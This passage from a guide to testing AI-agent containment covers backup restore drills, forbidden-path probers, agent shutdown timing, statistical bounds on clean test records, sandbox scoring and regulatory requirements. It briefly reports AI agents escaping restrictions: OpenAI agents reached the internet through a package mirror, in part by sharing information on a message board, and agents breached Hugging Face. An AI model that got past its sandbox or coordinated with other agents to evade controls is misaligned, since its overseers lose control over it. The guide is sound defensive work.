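The restore test passes only if the team can make and cancel a test booking, the number of bookings and their totals match records from the date of the backup, and both recovery objectives are met. For the recovery point, the team checks the largest gap between successive copies in the store. Recovery time is measured from when somebody orders the restore, so it includes time spent looking for a key or waiting for an administrator to answer the phone.

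A drill leaves out much of the work of a real recovery. In the booking company's time budget, the steps a drill covers are building the clean environment, copying the database, replacing secrets and checking the result, which together take 18.7 hours. After a real compromise, the team would also need 18.5 hours to stop the agent, preserve evidence, investigate and reconnect customers, for a total of 37.2 hours. A team could therefore finish the drill within a 24-hour objective and still miss that objective in a real recovery. If all the steps happened in sequence, the drill portion could take no more than 5.5 hours.

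### Checking forbidden network paths

The third test runs all the time. A small program called a prober runs in an environment with the same image, identity and network rules as the agent's, and regularly tries to reach places the agent must not reach. These should include the recovery account, other agents' machines, and an outside server that the company owns. The prober should try to reach that server directly, through each shared service, and through a name lookup. OpenAI has added automated probers since July 2026, along with tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program has reason to touch.

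Each attempt carries a unique number, and the outside server records any that arrive. The test fails if even one arrives, whether or not the prober receives a reply. The prober should also contact one permitted destination each time. If that fails too, the prober is probably broken, and its failure to reach blocked destinations is not evidence that the limits hold.

A check every five minutes finds a new hole in a tested path within about five minutes, while a monthly check would take 15 days on average. The prober finds only the holes somebody thought to test for, so people or capable models also need to search for others from time to time. OpenAI is developing tools for its own models to do this regularly.

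### Stopping every agent

The fourth test measures how long it takes to stop all agents. The person on call gives the command without warning, and the clock runs until the last request from any agent, or any program an agent started, reaches any service. The credential broker's log and the cloud provider's list of running machines can reveal unregistered agents that are still running when the dashboard shows every agent as stopped.

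The booking company could require that a shutdown stop all agent activity within five minutes, at any hour of the day. The right time limit depends on how much damage the agents could do before they stop. At PocketOS, even the fastest shutdown would have come too late. But if the booking company's agents are limited to deleting a combined 10 customer records an hour, an hour's delay would lose at most 10 records.

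Somebody also has to decide to give the command. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying, and then gives them 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is false. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour even if everyone met the targets. In a TechRadar column, Coder's chief executive argues for automatic shutdown as the first line of defence and a person on site as the second. A company that has automatic shutdown should trigger it during the test too, with a harmless imitation of the behaviour it is meant to stop.

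Replaying an old incident is another way to test alerts. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but engineers can easily build a monitor that catches an incident they have already studied, and the next incident may look different.

### When to repeat the tests

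These intervals are a reasonable starting point for the booking company.

| Test | Regular interval | Changes that require another run |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy a test backup | Weekly, by script | A new role, permission or tool; any change to the backup job or its locks |
| Restore everything | Every three months, with a small random sample restored each week | A new database version or encryption key; changed infrastructure definitions; the departure of a backup administrator |
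| Reach forbidden destinations | Every five minutes | Any change to the proxy, firewall, name lookups, shared services or the agent's image |
| Stop every agent | Monthly, sometimes at night | A new kind of agent, a new place where agents run or a new on-call team |

At GitLab, the live database ran version 9.6 while the backup program was for version 9.2. If a database upgrade had automatically triggered a trial restore, the team would have learned of the mismatch the same day.

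Each test needs one named owner, who reports to someone who can stop the agents until a failed test passes. GitLab appointed an owner for the safety of its data as part of its repairs after the outage, which also included hourly snapshots, automatic restore tests and a public page showing the state of its backups.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a control fails in a fraction *p* of all attempts. The chance that *n* independent attempts all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record that long would have only a 5% chance:

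(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below about 1%. It could be much lower, but the test cannot show that. A 1% rate is not reassuring for an agent that does 20 tasks a day, because it would mean a failure every five days on average. To show with the same confidence that the agent fails less than once in a year of 7,300 tasks, the company would need about 21,900 trials without a failure.

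The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a sandbox that, in its own evaluation, intercepted 100% of high-risk commands and rolled back successfully 100% of the time. These figures match those from Yan's experiment, which had only 20 attempts per category. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* states that none of the security company's attacking agents has escaped its sandbox. The value of that record depends on the number of attempts. Ten attempts without an escape would put the upper bound on the escape rate at 26%, and 1,000 would put it at 0.3%.

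OpenAI's timeline shows that a few blocked attempts are weak evidence that a limit holds. After OpenAI rebuilt its package mirror on 6 July 2026, the first three recorded attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. About 35 hours after the third, an agent got through. Three blocked attempts are compatible with a mirror that lets through as many as 63% of attempts.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. A prober that runs every five minutes makes 288 checks a day, but if nothing changes between them, they amount to little more than one check. A storage lock that blocks one deletion request will almost certainly block the same request 300 times, so trying different requests and identities is more useful. The bound is better suited to things that vary from one trial to the next, such as what a model does with a task or how quickly people answer an alert.

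Even a long record of independent trials applies only to the conditions of those trials. A more capable model may try things the tested one never did, since Anthropic finds that better models are better at discovering unexpected routes around restrictions. A changed configuration may contain a hole that did not exist during the trials. After either change, the count of trials restarts at zero, at least for the parts of the system that the change affects.

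An adversary that adapts is even harder to test for, because it doesn't choose its attempts at random. If one request in 10,000 gets past a filter, 300 random test requests will probably all fail, but an attacker who finds the one that works can use it every time. Agents can also learn from each other's attempts. On 8 May an OpenAI agent failed to reach the internet through the mirror. By 26 May others had succeeded, partly by using information that agents had left on their message board.

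For these reasons, a test report should include more than the score. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) argues that readers can interpret a result only if they also know the boundary under test, the evidence, the assumptions and the remaining risk. For the booking company, a useful entry would list the model, the version of the agent's image, the identities tried, the number of attempts, the date and anything nobody tested.

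### Scoring the sandbox

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, published by georgebuilds in March 2026, offers a way to compare sandboxes without attacking each one. georgebuilds presents it as a response to the many meanings of "sandboxed". It divides a sandbox into seven layers and rates the strength of each from 0 to 4. An operator can still loosen protection rated 2, the kernel makes protection rated 3 irreversible, and a rating of 4 means that the protected thing is not in the sandbox.

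A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely an operator can adjust each limit. The strength scores alone are enough to assess the booking company's agent after all the changes in earlier sections.

| Layer | The booking company's set-up | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | A new small virtual machine for each task | 4 |
| Resource limits | Memory, processor and disk space fixed when the machine starts | 4 |
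| Filesystem boundary | The machine's own disk, with no shared folders | 4 |
| Network boundary | A proxy on the host and a cloud firewall | 2 |
| Credential management | A broker outside the machine adds all secrets | 4 |
| Action governance | The broker refuses operations that the task does not need | 2 |
| Observability and audit | The broker and the log collector record requests | 2 |

*Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a copy of the project's scoring instructions, would allow a score of 3 for some network filters. But the company's administrators can loosen their firewall at any time, and the instructions advise choosing the lower score when in doubt. The engineer's approval of new code earns no points because the taxonomy counts only what the sandbox itself enforces.

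The instructions also list the minimum scores a sandbox needs to address each of seven threats. For example, a sandbox addresses data theft if its filesystem, network and credential layers all score at least 2. It addresses the destruction of remote resources, such as a cloud database, if it scores at least 2 for both network and action governance. The booking company's set-up meets the thresholds for all seven threats.

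But it would have received the same scores while the deployment role could still delete the backups, because that route ran through the repository and the pipeline, outside the sandbox, and the taxonomy does not cover it. The score is therefore a useful measure of the machine the agent works in, but almost no guide to whether the backups would survive. The TechRadar column also points out that no layer covers stopping an agent or recovering from it, and that the audit layer rates the logs but not how fast anyone reacts to them. The restore test and the stopping test address both gaps.

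The taxonomy still helps in choosing products, because it makes weaknesses easy to notice. E2B, for instance, scores 4 for compute isolation but 1 for credentials, because the agent can read its secrets. georgebuilds thinks the most common set-up is a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, and that it gives a false sense of security.

No product is strong in all seven layers, so the taxonomy recommends combining several and giving the combination the highest score that any of them gets in each layer. That score overstates the protection unless every request has to pass through the stronger product. For example, a broker that scores 4 adds little if the agent can still find the same keys in a file.

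The taxonomy's first version had scores for 26 products and was awaiting community review. Coder's chief executive points out that nearly all of the scores come from documentation rather than tests. The project includes a program that runs inside a sandbox and measures the layers directly. The program is safe to run often, and a changed result can reveal that somebody has altered the configuration. It cannot detect monitoring outside the sandbox, and it wrongly reports that some small virtual machines have no isolation, so a person has to read the results.

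### What standards and the law require

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, from the US standards agency NIST, is a catalogue of security controls that American federal agencies follow and many companies use voluntarily. Its control CP-9 requires organisations to back up data, system software and documentation often enough to meet their recovery objectives, and to protect the copies. Testing appears in enhancements, which are additions that apply only to some systems. One requires regular checks that the copies are readable and intact, and another requires restoring selected functions from a sample of the backups. A third enhancement requires two qualified people to carry out any deletion of designated backups.

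CP-10 requires an organisation to be able to return a system to a known state within a set time after a failure or compromise. NIST has moved the enhancement for testing a full recovery from CP-10 to CP-4, the control on testing contingency plans, though Open Security Architecture's *CP-10 Information System Recovery And Reconstitution* still lists it under CP-10. NIST's latest update to the catalogue, in August 2025, changed neither CP-9 nor CP-10.

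Both controls let each organisation set the numbers. An agency could test its backups once a year and comply fully, even if they stopped working the day after the test.

NIST also publishes the *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (SP 800-184; Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2016), which gives non-binding advice on planning, step-by-step playbooks, testing and improvement. Federal News Network's *NIST gifts guidebook for recovering from cyber attack* quotes its advice to improve plans by "periodically validating the recovery capabilities themselves" and to run exercises so that staff know what to do without having to think.

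The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Article 11 requires them to test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year and after substantive changes to systems that support critical or important functions. Except at the smallest firms, the tests must include cyberattack scenarios and switching to backups. Article 12 requires periodic tests of backup and restore procedures. A firm that restores data on its own systems must use systems that are physically and logically separate from the source, and it must check the integrity of the data afterwards. Some small firms have lighter duties. Regulators can require the most important firms to undergo a simulated attack at least every three years.

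DORA does not bind the booking company, though a bank that depended on its software might demand similar tests by contract. Neither the two NIST controls nor DORA's articles on backups specifically call for the first of the four tests, an attack on the backups with an agent's credentials, so an organisation can comply with all of them without running it.

### The minimum set-up

A developer working alone has the least time for any of this. Apache Magpie, an open-source project, publishes a set-up for developers who run coding agents on their own computers. It protects against an agent that reads a password file while trying to be helpful, planted text meant to obtain credentials, and keys that a session inherits from the developer's environment. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* states that this "reduces [the risk] to the project tree" but does not eliminate it, so the developer still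 needs a copy of the project somewhere else.

The table gives the minimum testing that seems acceptable for three kinds of operator. These minimums are a judgement based on the evidence in this and earlier sections, and no standard prescribes them.

| | Single developer | Company with an operations agent | Frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent runs | Operating-system sandbox limited to the project; virtual machine for strangers' code | New small virtual machine for each task | Virtual machines on hosts reserved for one level of trust; separate hardware for hacking tests |
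| Network | Blocked except for listed sites | Listed destinations and operations, with a proxy and a separately managed firewall | No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work; two independent layers |
| Credentials | No production keys where the agent can read them | Broker that adds a short-lived token for each task | The same, with no credential shared between runs |
| Destructive actions | Deletion protection; the developer runs these commands personally | Separate accounts, delayed deletion and approval by two people | The same, and no workload can change its own limits |
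| Backups | Weekly copy on one of several disks that stay unplugged | Daily locked copies in a separate account for 35 days, and one copy offline or with another provider | The same for code, data, logs and model checkpoints, under administrators outside the research teams |
| Stopping the agent | Shut down its environment and revoke its tokens | One command that the on-call engineer can give alone | The same command, automatic shutdown after severe alerts and staff on call day and night |
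| Tests | Attack a test copy and restore the project on another computer twice a year | All four tests at the intervals above | All four, plus attacks by the most capable model available before each new model runs, and an outside review |
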